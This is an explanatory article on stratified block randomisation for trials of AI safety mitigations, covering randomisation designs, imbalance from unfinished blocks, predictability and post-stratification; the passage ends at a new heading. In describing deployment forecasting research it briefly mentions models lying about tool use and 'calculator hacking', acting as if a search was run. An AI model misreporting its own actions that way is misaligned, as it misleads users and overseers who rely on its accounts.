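# Stratified block randomisation for trials of AI safety mitigations across many deployment segments

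## What is being randomised, and why randomise at all?

Stratified block randomisation is a method for deciding which participants in an experiment receive a treatment. The experimenter sorts participants into groups, or strata, by facts known before the experiment starts, such as a patient's clinic and age. Within each stratum, the experimenter assigns treatment at random in small blocks, each with a balanced mix of treated and untreated participants. Clinical researchers use the method to keep treated and untreated patients similar in characteristics that affect recovery.

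An AI developer can use stratified block randomisation, a method from clinical trials, to test whether a new safeguard works. A drug trial might recruit a few hundred patients at a dozen hospitals, whereas a chatbot has users in hundreds of combinations of country, language, product and customer type, with most users in a handful of them. Whether the method's statistical guarantees still hold in this setting depends largely on an early choice between randomising individual users and randomising whole portions of the traffic.

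### Mitigations, segments and an invented example

A safety mitigation is a change meant to reduce harm from a deployed AI system. It might be an output classifier (a second model that checks replies before the user sees them), a new policy on what the system refuses, or an on-screen warning. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a mitigation applied to individual accounts. A model estimates from usage patterns and other signals whether the account holder is under 18, and if it estimates that they are, ChatGPT restricts content such as violent role play. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes another mitigation, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation.

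A deployment segment is a part of the system's traffic that the developer defines before the trial, such as free-plan users of the consumer app in Brazil who write in Portuguese. The definition has to come first because the mitigation could otherwise change who is in each segment. For example, a warning might drive some users from one product to another, which would change the segments if the developer sorted users by the product they ended up in.

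The numbers from here on come from an invented example. A developer has 10 million users in 400 segments, and the k-th largest segment holds a share of users proportional to 1/k. Without the mitigation, 30 users in every 100,000 meet with harm during the trial, where "harm" means at least one reply that a grader marks as harmful. That makes 3,000 users in all. If the rate is the same everywhere, the segments look like this:

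| Segment, by size | Users | Share of all users | Harmed users without the mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1.52 million | 15% | about 457 |
| 10th | 152,000 | 1.5% | about 46 |
| 200th | 7,600 | 0.08% | about 2 |
| 400th (smallest) | 3,800 | 0.04% | about 1 |

The ten largest segments hold 45% of the users. The 200 smallest together hold about 10%, fewer than the largest segment alone. The 1/k rule is only a convenience, but such uneven sizes are realistic. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* reports a long tail in the sizes of its "tenants", the companies, schools and agencies that use its products.

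### What counts as an effect

In a trial of a mitigation, users in the treatment arm get the mitigation and users in the control arm keep the existing system. Statisticians define the mitigation's effect on a single user by comparing two potential outcomes: *Y*(1), what happens with the mitigation, and *Y*(0), what happens without it. If 1 stands for harm and 0 for no harm, a user who would get dangerous dosage advice without the mitigation and a refusal with it has *Y*(0) = 1 and *Y*(1) = 0, so the effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) = −1.

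Nobody can ever see both numbers for one person. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, build their whole account on that gap: since one unit reveals only one of its outcomes, the experimenter needs many units and has to know how each came to be treated or not. The target is then an average. For *N* users, the average treatment effect is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\big).$$

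Suppose 3,000 of the 10 million users would come to harm if nobody had the mitigation, and 2,400 if everybody did. The average treatment effect is then −6 per 100,000 users.

The notation relies on an unstated assumption that a user's outcome depends only on that user's own treatment. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference. For example, if one employee's unprotected assistant drafts a harmful message that a protected colleague then receives, the colleague's outcome depends on the employee's assignment as well as their own, so the colleague has more than two potential outcomes.

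### Why not measure before and after?

The simplest way to judge a mitigation is to measure the harm rate, switch the mitigation on for everyone and measure again. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's recent changes cut replies that fell short of its guidelines on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance by 65 to 80%. The post mentions no group of users who kept the old version over the same weeks. The model itself clearly changed, because automated graders rated the new version 92% compliant and the previous one 27% on a fixed set of more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations. It is harder to say how much of the fall in live traffic came from the update. OpenAI estimates that around 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it acknowledges that these conversations are so rare that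 small differences in measurement can shift the reported numbers significantly.

Health researchers have long distrusted this kind of comparison. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* describes a care-coordination service for older people that appeared to reduce days in hospital. Patients may have joined after a health crisis, in which case many would have gone back to fewer hospital visits anyway. This is regression to the mean, and AI developers are exposed to it too because they tend to add safeguards after a bad week. A secular trend, which is a change already under way for unrelated reasons, can also distort the comparison.

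Some of the best public figures on how much misbehaviour rates vary on a live AI system come from OpenAI researchers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026, mainly to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and used a grading model to look for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. After each release, they checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic.

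The median variation in a category's rate within a single deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the most extreme changes came with a new model.

Williams and colleagues caution that updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and other adjustments during a deployment confound the comparison, so some of the variation reflects OpenAI's own changes rather than a drift in what users asked. Small counts must also contribute, because the GPT-5.2 sample has fewer than 30,000 conversations a week, and a misbehaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would turn up only once or twice. Larger samples would reduce that noise, but they wouldn't separate the effect of a new classifier from that of a prompt edit made in the same week. Such an edit misleads a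 before-and-after comparison as much as a change in usage during a school holiday does.

Rates of hateful content show how misleading a before-and-after comparison could be. The rate was 11.4 per 100,000 replies under GPT-5, 38.0 under GPT-5.1, 17.8 under GPT-5.2 and 39.0 under GPT-5.4. If OpenAI had launched a useless hate-speech filter on the day it moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the filter would have appeared to halve the rate.

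For now, the simulation looks better suited to screening a mitigation before launch than to measuring its effect on users. It shows two models' replies to the same conversation, which is close to seeing both potential outcomes, but it stops after one reply and so misses whatever the user does next. Its forecasts are also still rough. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's shorter account of the work, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Errors of that size would hide the effect of a mitigation that cuts harm by a fifth. Comparing simulated runs with and without the mitigation ought to cancel part of the error, and Williams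 and colleagues think many of the largest errors are engineering problems that they can fix.

A well-chosen comparison group helps, but *How to study improvement interventions* warns that researchers often choose controls for superficial similarities, such as hospital size or location. The same problem would arise with OpenAI's age prediction. OpenAI scheduled the European Union launch for some weeks after the main one, to account for regional requirements, so users there could in principle have served as controls in the meantime. But they differ from other users in language, law and much else, any of which could change the harm rate.

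With random assignment, the developer doesn't need to find an untreated group that resembles the treated one. When a random draw decides who gets the mitigation, treatment is not systematically related to age, language, vulnerability or any other user characteristic, including those the developer never recorded. Control and treated users also experience the same news, holidays and prompt edits. Chance can still put a larger share of vulnerable users in one arm, but the developer knows how users were assigned and can therefore calculate how large such imbalances tend to be.

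### Two designs

A developer can make the random draw in two quite different ways.

| | User-level design | Segment-level design |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of randomisation | One user | One whole segment |
| Role of the segments | Strata | Clusters, which the developer may group into strata or pairs |
| In the invented example | About half the users in every segment get the mitigation | 200 segments get the mitigation and 200 do not |
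| Number of units | 10 million | 400 |
| Inside any one segment | Both arms | One arm only |
| Suits a mitigation that switches on | Per user | Per country or per customer |

Stratified block randomisation can be used in both the user-level design, where the strata contain users, and the segment-level design, where they contain segments. In the segment-level design, a developer might put the eight largest segments in one stratum and treat four of them.

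The way the mitigation works usually determines the unit of randomisation. Age prediction acts on single accounts, so the user is the obvious unit. For the safety notes that ChatGPT carries between conversations, the unit can't be smaller than a user, because a note from Monday can change a reply on Thursday. Randomising each conversation separately would mix the two arms within one person. A developer who needs to know the mitigation's effect in one particular segment also has to randomise users. If the trial randomises whole segments, Brazil either has the mitigation or lacks it, and the trial cannot separate the mitigation's effect there from other differences between Brazil and the other segments.

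For other mitigations, the developer has to randomise each segment as a single unit. An employer may insist on one refusal policy for all its staff, or a country's rules may require the same warning for everybody. Microsoft gives the example of a chat feature that only some members of a group can use, which would confuse everyone involved. Interference is another reason to randomise whole segments. If users influence each other within a segment but not across segments, giving the whole segment the same treatment keeps those influences within one arm.

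Randomising whole groups is an accepted practice. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan, 2024) cites a survey in which more than 75% of the randomised experiments in leading economics journals between 2001 and 2016 did so. But it makes small effects harder to detect. On Microsoft's products, the smallest effect detectable by randomising whole tenants was at least ten times as large as the smallest detectable by randomising users, and Microsoft advises randomising tenants only when necessary. A developer who is free to randomise users should probably do so.

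### Putting the segments together

The user-level design amounts to 400 small trials side by side, and the developer has to combine their results. The stratified estimator takes the difference between the arms in each stratum and averages those differences by stratum size. Athey and Imbens give it in this form, with slightly different notation:

$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{N_g}{N}\left(\bar{Y}_{t,g}-\bar{Y}_{c,g}\right)$$

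*G* is the number of strata, *N<sub>g</sub>* is the number of users in stratum *g*, and *N* is the total number of users. The two barred terms are the observed harm rates among treated and control users in stratum *g*. In the invented example, the largest segment has a weight of 0.152 and the smallest has a weight of 0.00038.

If the trial treats the same fraction of users in every segment, the formula gives the same answer as pooling all users and subtracting one harm rate from the other. *Regression-adjusted average treatment effect estimates in stratified randomized experiments* (2019) also covers trials in which the fraction differs between strata, as it would in a cautious rollout. The weighting matters a great deal in those trials.

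Suppose a trial has two segments and the mitigation does nothing. The large segment has a million users and a harm rate of 20 per 100,000, and the developer treats 10% of them. The small one has 100,000 users and a harm rate of 100 per 100,000, and the developer treats half. Pooling the segments gives 70 harmed users among 150,000 treated, or 47 per 100,000, against 230 among 950,000 controls, or 24 per 100,000. The mitigation appears to roughly double the harm rate because a larger share of the treatment arm comes from the high-risk segment. The stratified estimator compares treated users with controls within each segment, where the harm rates are equal, so it gives an effect of zero.

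In the segment-level design, each segment contains only one arm, so the arms can only be compared across segments, and the formula cannot be used with single segments as strata.

### How far to trust the estimate

A different random draw would have given a somewhat different estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over all the draws that could have happened. A developer who logs every user still has uncertainty to measure because, as Athey and Imbens point out, complete records leave half of the potential outcomes unseen.

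For a trial that randomises *N* users without strata, Bai and colleagues give the variance of the difference between the arms, which is the square of the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{V_t}{N_t}+\frac{V_c}{N_c}-\frac{V_\tau}{N}$$

The numbers of treated and control users are *N*<sub>t</sub> and *N*<sub>c</sub>. *V*<sub>t</sub> and *V*<sub>c</sub> measure how much outcomes vary from user to user with and without the mitigation, respectively, and *V*<sub>τ</sub> measures how much the effect itself varies. Analysts cannot estimate *V*<sub>τ</sub> from the data, because they would need to see the same user's outcome both with and without the mitigation. They therefore leave out the last term, which makes the standard error too large if anything. Statisticians call such a method conservative.

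If the trial has 5 million users in each arm and finds 30 harmed per 100,000 in the control arm and 24 in the treatment arm, the estimate is −6 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 1.04. (Leaving out the last term inflates the standard error by about 3% here, if the mitigation never causes a harm of its own.) A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about −8 to −4. The 95% describes the procedure: over many repetitions of the random draw, about 95% of intervals built this way should contain the true effect. The share that actually contain it is the interval's coverage.

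The false-positive rate is the probability that a test indicates an effect when there is none. Researchers usually set it at 5%, a convention that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. At that rate, a developer who runs trials of 100 mitigations that have no effect should expect about five to appear to change the harm rate, for better or worse.

These calculations apply to the user-level design. In the segment-level design, the developer makes 400 random assignments instead of 10 million, and users in the same segment tend to behave alike. Microsoft warns that treating these users as independent will probably understate the variance and make ordinary fluctuation look like an effect. The interval from −8 to −4 would then be far too narrow, even if the developer had randomised correctly and counted every harm.

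## How does stratified block randomisation work, and what does it balance?

The simplest way to randomise is to flip a coin for each participant, but in a small trial this can leave the arms very unequal in size. Among 20 patients, coin flips produce a split of 14 to 6 or worse about 12% of the time. Several heads in a row are more likely than people tend to think (Broglio, 2018). Blocks prevent lopsided splits by making the arms equal again every few participants within each stratum.

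### The procedure

In the user-level design, users join the trial one at a time, each on their first visit after it starts. For every new arrival, the assignment software does three things:

1. It looks up the facts that define the strata, such as country, language, product and customer type, and finds the user's stratum.
2. If that stratum has no block in progress, it draws one at random. With blocks of four and equal arms, the possible blocks are TTCC, TCTC, TCCT, CTTC, CTCT and CCTT, where T means treatment and C means control. Each has a one-in-six chance.
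3. It gives the user the next free place in the block and keeps them in that arm for the rest of the trial.

Suppose one stratum contains free-plan users of the consumer app in Brazil who write in Portuguese, and another contains business users of a coding tool in Norway who write in Norwegian. The software draws TCCT as Brazil's first block and CCTT as Norway's, and eight users arrive:

| Arrival | Stratum | Place in block | Arm |
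|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brazil | 1st of TCCT | T |
| 2 | Brazil | 2nd of TCCT | C |
| 3 | Norway | 1st of CCTT | C |
| 4 | Brazil | 3rd of TCCT | C |
| 5 | Norway | 2nd of CCTT | C |
| 6 | Brazil | 4th of TCCT | T |
| 7 | Brazil | 1st of CTTC | C |
| 8 | Norway | 3rd of CCTT | T |

The sixth arrival completes Brazil's first block, so the seventh starts a new one. If the trial stopped after eight users, Brazil would have two treated users and three controls, and Norway would have one treated user and two controls. The overall split would be three treated users and five controls, because each unfinished block happens to have one extra control. Norway's next user is certain to get the mitigation, which matters if anybody can see the sequence.

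The arms can differ in size. A developer who wants to treat only 10% of users can use blocks of ten with one T and nine Cs.

Statisticians usually trace block randomisation to Austin Bradford Hill's *The clinical trial* (1951), and its use within strata to a 1974 paper by Marvin Zelen on randomising and stratifying patients. Both wrote about clinics, where patients arrive over months and nobody knows how many will come.

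Economists often mean something different by stratified or block randomisation. They tend to have a full list of participants before they start, so they can sort the list into strata and treat an exact share of each one in a single draw. In the "finely stratified" designs that Bai, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) analyse, the experimenter divides the units into groups of a fixed size and treats a set proportion of each group. A group might be the four most similar villages on the list, whereas a block of four in a clinic is whichever four patients in the stratum arrived one after another. The word "block" can also mean the whole stratum, as it does in Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012), *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*.

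The economists' version suits the segment-level design, since the developer knows all 400 segments in advance. Sorting whole segments into strata can be worth doing. In *Value of Stratification in Cluster-Randomized Experiments*, Hut, Mason and colleagues (2023) found that sorting Amazon's very uneven clusters of advertisers into 64 strata gave 7 to 14% more precision than randomising them without strata. Trials that enrol users as they arrive need the clinical version, because the developer can't know beforehand which accounts will be active or who will sign up.

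### What the blocks even out

The blocks directly balance the numbers of treated and control users in each stratum. With equal arms and blocks of four, the two numbers never differ by more than two.

The blocks therefore also balance the characteristics that define the strata. If half the users in every segment get the mitigation, give or take two users, then the share of Brazilians is nearly the same in both arms. So are the shares of Portuguese speakers, business customers, and any combination of these characteristics, such as Brazilian business customers.

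Only chance balances users' other characteristics. Suppose that 1% of users are going through an emotional crisis, which the developer cannot record. Of the 100,000 such users in the invented example, about 50,000 would land in each arm, and the typical difference between the arms (one standard deviation) would be about 315 users, which is negligible. The balance is rougher within small segments. The smallest has about 38 such users, and the typical difference there would be about six, for instance 22 against 16. Blocking on country or product changes neither difference much.

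Stratification also helps balance an unrecorded characteristic if that characteristic is correlated with the strata. If teenagers mostly use the free consumer app, balancing the trial arms by product also partly balances them by age. Gualavisi, Hut and Islam measured this kind of effect in *Stratification Benefits in Experimental Design*, using data from Amazon experiments with roughly 30,000 to 180,000 units. Randomising within 48 to 64 strata reduced imbalances in background characteristics by 54 to 92%, and balance also improved on characteristics they hadn't used to form the strata.

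They also warn that stratifying may create imbalance in variables that are negatively correlated with the stratifying ones. It is hard to see why, because strata that balance one variable should also balance those negatively correlated with it. Assignment within each stratum is also still random, so the warning probably shouldn't worry a developer.

Blocks also balance calendar time. Suppose Brazilian schools break up halfway through the trial and many teenagers join. With blocks of four, the numbers of treated and control users who have joined by any given date differ by at most two in each stratum, so neither arm can get many more of a stratum's holiday arrivals than the other. Such an imbalance can cause what clinical statisticians call chronological bias, and van der Pas (2019), in *Merged block randomisation*, suggests that protection against it is one reason blocks remain so popular.

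Coin flips don't systematically favour one arm over time, so blocks only remove imbalances that arise by chance. If a million users join in one week, coin flips typically leave the arms about 1,000 users apart, or 0.1% of the week's arrivals. Blocking is therefore valuable for a hospital that recruits six patients a month, but it hardly matters for a chatbot with millions of users, except perhaps in the smallest segments.

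Blocks have two limits that are easy to miss on a live product. First, they group users by the date they joined the trial, which can differ from when they used the product. Heavy users will mostly join on the first day because they visit every day, and a block of first-day arrivals can put a user who stays for a month with one who never returns. Second, blocks only balance time if the treated share stays fixed. Suppose a cautious developer treats 1% of arrivals in the first week and 50% in the second. Almost everyone from the first week is then a control, so any change in the harm rate between the weeks looks like an effect of the mitigation. Treating each week as a separate stratum fixes this.

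### How much imbalance do unfinished blocks leave?

Each completed block is balanced, so any imbalance in arm sizes comes from blocks left unfinished when recruitment stops, at most one per stratum.

Score each treated place +1 and each control place −1, so that the sum of the scores is the difference between the arms. A single place is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its variance is 1. The *b* scores in a full block always add up to zero, which means that a +1 in one place makes a −1 a little more likely in the others. For the total to have no variance, the covariance between any two places must be −1/(*b* − 1). After *k* places, there are *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances to add up:

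$$\mathrm{Var}(D_k)=k-\frac{k(k-1)}{b-1}=\frac{k(b-k)}{b-1}$$

With blocks of four, the variance of the difference in arm sizes is 1 after one place is filled, 4/3 after two, 1 after three and 0 when the block is complete. After two places, the two of the six possible blocks that begin with TT or CC have a difference of two, and the other four have no difference, so the average squared difference is 8/6 = 4/3.

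If a stratum is much larger than a block, recruitment is about equally likely to stop at any point in the block. Averaging over *k* from 0 to *b* − 1 then gives (*b* + 1)/6, which is 5/6 for blocks of four. The strata are independent of one another, so for *G* strata the variance of the overall difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)\approx\frac{G(b+1)}{6}.$$

With 400 strata and blocks of four, the difference in size between the two arms has a variance of 333, or a standard deviation of about 18 users. Assigning 10 million users by coin flip gives a standard deviation of 3,162, the square root of 10 million. Anisimov, Yeung and Coad (2017), in *Imbalance properties of centre-stratified permuted-block and complete randomisation*, derive the same formula for trials with many clinics, as well as versions for more than two arms.

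The formula does not include the number of users, so a trial with hundreds of strata and only hundreds of participants would also have an imbalance of about 18, which is negligible among 10 million users but not among hundreds. If the invented trial had only 400 users, one in each segment, every user would take the first place in a new block. Each assignment would then be a coin flip, and the standard deviation of the imbalance would be 20 with or without blocks. This is why *Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors* (1975) calls permuted blocks within strata inadequate once the number of strata approaches the number of patients.

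Clinical trials can get close to that point. *The Risk of Imbalance in Treatment Assignments* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues) describes a plan to enrol 500 patients in 25 countries, stratified by country and one two-level risk factor, with five arms and blocks of five. Up to 50 blocks could be unfinished at the end, when each arm is supposed to have only 100 patients. In a smaller example with 24 patients, eight strata and three arms, each arm should have eight patients, but there is an 18.4% chance that two given arms differ by three or more.

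The averaging step also needs care in small trials. In 1988, Hallstrom and Davis published the variance of the imbalance, with simple versions for two situations. When strata are large, they assumed that the number of patients in the last block is equally likely to take any value, as above. When strata are small compared with a block, they assumed that this number follows a binomial distribution, since most strata never finish their first block. Zhang and colleagues later worked out the exact distribution and found cases between the two where neither assumption holds, such as blocks of five with an average of four patients per stratum.

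The large-stratum formula is still fairly accurate when strata are not very large. In simulations with four arms and blocks of eight, Anisimov and colleagues found it was about 4% off when clinics averaged eight patients, but about 30% off when they averaged 2.3. The smallest segment in the invented example has 3,800 users and the blocks hold four, so the formula is safe to use there.

Unequal numbers also reduce a trial's power only slightly. Anisimov and colleagues simulated trials of 220 to 264 patients across 50 clinics and found that at most four extra patients made up for the power lost to imbalance. In a small trial, the bigger concern is that one arm may end up with sicker patients.

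### Can anyone guess the next assignment?

The drawback of blocks is that they make some assignments predictable. With blocks of four, anyone who has seen the first three assignments knows the fourth. Van der Pas notes that the third is also certain when the first two match, which happens a third of the time. Someone who always guesses the arm with fewer assignments so far in the block, and flips a coin when the arms are equal, will be right about 71% of the time.

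In a clinic, this leads to selection bias. A doctor who works out that the next patient will get the new operation can ask a frail patient to come back tomorrow, which makes the new operation look better than it is. Van der Pas cites a survey in which 16% of clinicians and research nurses admitted to keeping track of past assignments to predict future ones. This requires knowing what earlier patients received, so the danger is greatest in unmasked trials.

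The usual remedy is to vary the block size at random. According to *Properties of permuted-block randomization in clinical trials* (1988), this reduces the bias that comes from knowing an assignment for certain, and removes it only if the staff don't know which sizes are possible. The bias that comes from guessing remains. The same guessing strategy is right 75% of the time with blocks of two, so mixing twos and fours makes assignments easier to guess than using fours alone.

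Van der Pas proposes merged blocks instead. The experimenter prepares two sequences, each made of blocks of two, and flips a coin for each new patient to decide which sequence supplies the next assignment. Neither sequence is ever more than one assignment out of balance, so the arms never differ by more than two, the same limit as with blocks of four. With merged blocks, though, the third assignment is certain only a quarter of the time.

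Other schemes don't use blocks. Efron's biased coin assigns each patient to the arm with fewer patients with a probability of, say, two thirds, which sets no firm limit on the imbalance. The "big stick" design uses fair coin flips until the difference in arm sizes reaches a set limit, then assigns the next patient to the smaller arm. In van der Pas's simulations of one clinic and of ten, no method was best on both balance and unpredictability.

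*Sequential treatment assignment with balancing for prognostic factors* introduced minimisation, which deals with the problem of too many strata. When a new user arrives from Brazil, writing in Portuguese on the free plan, the software counts the Brazilians, Portuguese speakers and free-plan users already in each arm. It adds up the imbalances that each possible assignment would leave and chooses the arm with the smaller total, often with some randomness. This balances each characteristic separately but does not try to balance every combination. According to a Mayo Clinic report, the table of counts is the same size however many levels each factor has, so 200 countries are no harder to handle than two.

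It is hard to see who would exploit predictable blocks in the user-level design, because users enrol themselves by visiting and no doctor decides whom to enrol. An attacker might want an account without the mitigation, but they can find one by opening several accounts and testing each, and blocks make this only slightly easier. With blocks of four, five accounts opened in a row in a quiet segment must include at least one control, whereas with coin flips they would include one 97% of the time.

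Staff are a more plausible worry. An account manager who decides when a business customer's employees join could use the assignment log to time a difficult group's entry so that it falls in the arm they prefer. If human graders see conversations in order of arrival, and an on-screen warning reveals some users' arms, they could work out other users' arms and may judge those conversations differently. Both problems are easy to solve by restricting access to the log and shuffling the conversations before grading.

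In the segment-level design, the developer assigns all the segments at once, so there is no next assignment to guess. However, the developer may be tempted to redraw the list if they dislike the result.

### Blocks, or a hash and an adjustment afterwards?

Large online platforms generally assign users with a hash function instead of keeping queues of blocks. The function turns the user's account number and the trial's name into a number that behaves like a random draw, and the platform treats the user if that number falls in the lower half of its range. This works like a coin flip that always lands the same way for the same user, and any server can compute the result without knowing anyone else's assignment.

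When the developer randomises without regard to segment, segments split unevenly between the arms by chance. Unofficial Google Data Science's *LSOS experiments* (2016), which calls segments "slices", explains that this variation adds noise to the comparison. The developer can remove most of the noise after the trial by using the stratified estimator, which statisticians call post-stratification when the randomisation ignored the strata.

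Miratrix and colleagues illustrate it with PAC-Man, a trial of a heart-monitoring catheter in 1,013 critically ill patients. By bad luck, 278 of the 507 patients at lower risk of death got the catheter, against 228 of the 506 at higher risk. The outcome was survival adjusted for quality of life, and the simple difference between the arms was −0.13, which made the catheter look close to harmless. Sorting patients into four strata by predicted risk changed the estimate to −0.27. The researchers calculate that this adjustment cut the variance by at least 12%. In their primer, Bai and colleagues call this kind of bad luck ex-post bias, meaning that the simple difference is right on average over all possible random assignments but off target given the one that happened.

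Blocking on risk would have prevented the imbalance in the first place. What does it cost to correct it afterwards instead? In a stratum of *N<sub>g</sub>* users, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly proportional to 1/*N*<sub>t</sub> + 1/*N*<sub>c</sub>, which is smallest when the arms are equal. If the arms differ by *D*, it grows by a factor of about 1 + *D*²/*N<sub>g</sub>*². Coin flips make *D*² equal to *N<sub>g</sub>* on average, so the factor is about

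$$1+\frac{1}{N_g}.$$

Post-stratification therefore loses as much precision as dropping one user per stratum would. If outcomes are equally variable in every segment, the hypothetical trial loses the equivalent of 400 of its 10 million users, or 0.004% of its precision. Miratrix and colleagues prove more generally that the difference in variance between blocking and post-stratification shrinks with the square of the sample size.

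Post-stratifying loses a serious amount of precision when strata are tiny. Miratrix and colleagues simulated trials with one stratum for every ten participants, formed from a variable unrelated to the outcome. Post-stratifying made the variance about 15% higher than making no adjustment, whatever the size of the trial. If a stratum has users in only one arm, its effect can't be estimated, and the analyst has to merge it with another. When every stratum has users in both arms, post-stratification is equivalent to stratified randomisation in the following sense, as *Stratified Permutational Berry–Esseen Bounds and Their Applications to Statistics* (2025) shows. Given the number of users in each arm of each stratum, the post-stratified estimate has the same distribution as if the experimenter had fixed those numbers in advance.

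The best-known practical comparison comes from Netflix. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie and Aurisset, 2016) describes a live system that used block randomisation, though not under that name. Each stratum had its own queue of shuffled 100-place blocks, so the company could set the treated share to any whole percentage. The paper compares this system with post-stratification and with CUPED, which subtracts from each user's outcome the part predicted by that user's earlier data. For each method, Xie and Aurisset simulated 100,000 A/A tests, in which both arms get the same product and the true effect is zero, and measured how much the estimates varied. The outcomes were whether customers stayed and whether their streaming hours exceeded each of seven thresholds.

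When a single machine made all the assignments, block randomisation and post-stratification did about equally well. But Netflix needed many machines to handle its traffic, and each kept its own queue for every stratum, which left far more blocks unfinished. For existing customers, this more than halved the benefit of blocking. Xie and Aurisset recommended adjusting after assignment instead, because it took fewer resources and let analysts choose their variables later.

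The machines increased the imbalance so much because each kept its own queue for every segment. In the invented example, the imbalance formula gives an overall standard deviation of about 82 users for blocks of 100 on one machine. With 200 machines, the trial would have 80,000 queues and a standard deviation of roughly 1,200, more than a third of the coin-flip figure. In the small segments, most queues would never complete a block. A single shared queue per segment would solve this, but every server would then have to check it before serving a new user.

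Gualavisi and colleagues' newer results on precision match Netflix's. They drew 100 random assignments for each method and found that stratifying before or after assignment gave virtually identical gains. Standard errors fell by about 10% in their smaller samples and 5% in the larger ones. Stratifying beforehand was better only for visible balance, which they consider useful when stakeholders want to see that the groups are alike.

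A more dramatic result comes from the Indian social media company ShareChat. In *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification*, Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues (2026) combined post-stratification with CUPED in more than 40 live experiments on user spending, and report needing about 45% less traffic. They didn't test blocking, and a safety team should be careful about applying the figure to its own trial. They attribute the gain to giving less weight to the biggest spenders, fewer than 0.01% of users, and advise against the method when an experiment is mainly about those users. In a safety trial, the few extreme users may well be the ones who come to harm. A stratified estimator that weights each stratum by its true population share shouldn't underweight any group, so part of the gain may come from estimating a slightly different quantity.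 The false-positive rate was also 6.1% instead of 5%, though with so few experiments that could be chance.

For rare harms, neither approach can add much precision, because strata help only to the extent that they predict the outcome. At Netflix, earlier streaming predicted later streaming well, and the variance for existing customers fell by up to 40%. It barely fell for new customers, because the company knew little about them. Harm is much harder to predict. Suppose half of the 10 million users are in segments where 10 in every 100,000 come to harm, and half are in segments where 50 do. Despite this fivefold difference in risk, the segment accounts for only about 0.013% of the variance in who is harmed, since nearly everyone in both groups is unharmed. Perfect blocking would therefore reduce the variance of the estimate by about 0.013%, and a hash followed by the stratified estimator would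 reduce it by about 0.009%.

A developer who randomises millions of users should probably use the hash. The stratified estimator is still useful, because it gives an estimate for each segment and weights the segments correctly if the treated share differs between them. Blocks make more sense for a small pilot, such as 300 employees spread over a dozen business customers, where coin flips could easily leave one customer with almost no controls.

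Blocking has one advantage unrelated to variance, which is that it forces the experimenter to choose the strata before seeing any outcomes. Miratrix and colleagues think the importance of this is hard to overstate. They quote the statistician William Gosset, who complained in 1923 that correcting figures afterwards "savors of cooking". The same complaint applies to an analyst who can try country, then language, then customer type until the mitigation appears to work. A developer who assigns users by hash can avoid it by writing down the segments and the estimator before assigning the first user.

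## What must the analysis do for its error rates to be correct?

A developer who randomises correctly can still get the wrong false-positive rate if the standard error doesn't match the way they randomised. In *Added values*, Senn (2004) sums up Ronald Fisher's defence of randomisation as "As ye randomise so shall ye analyse". Senn adds that people who run clinical trials rarely follow this rule, and that Fisher rarely did either.

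The rule is easiest to follow in the user-level design when the number of strata is fixed and every stratum is large, for example ten world regions with a million users each. Most textbook theory covers this case. The theory fits the invented example less well, because that example has 400 segments, some with only one or two harmed users.

### Neyman's variance

The stratified estimator is a weighted average of separate comparisons, one per stratum. The strata are randomised independently, so the variance of the average is the sum of the separate variances, each multiplied by the square of its stratum's weight. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the variance of a single comparison in the 1920s, and applying his formula to each stratum gives

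$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\frac{N_g}{N}\right)^2\left(\frac{V_{t,g}}{N_{t,g}}+\frac{V_{c,g}}{N_{c,g}}-\frac{V_{\tau,g}}{N_g}\right).$$

The symbols are the same as in the unstratified formula, with *g* marking the stratum. Differences in harm rate between strata don't appear in this formula, because every comparison is within a stratum.

As before, analysts have to leave out the last term. This makes the confidence interval too wide unless the mitigation has the same effect on every user in a stratum, in which case the term is zero.

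We can't tell from the data how much too wide the interval is. Suppose the mitigation lowers the harm rate from 30 to 24 per 100,000 in every stratum, with equal arms. If it prevents six of every 30 harms and causes none, the standard error is about 3% too large, the same as without strata. But a new refusal policy could produce the same two rates by preventing all 30 harms and causing 24 new ones. For example, it might turn away people in distress so abruptly that graders mark the reply as harmful. The effect would then vary so much between users that the standard error would be 41% too large, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true average effect 99.4% of the time.

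The error is in the safe direction in both cases. A developer may still care which case applies, because a policy that moves harm from one group of people to another is very different from one that only prevents harm.

### What happens if the analysis ignores the strata?

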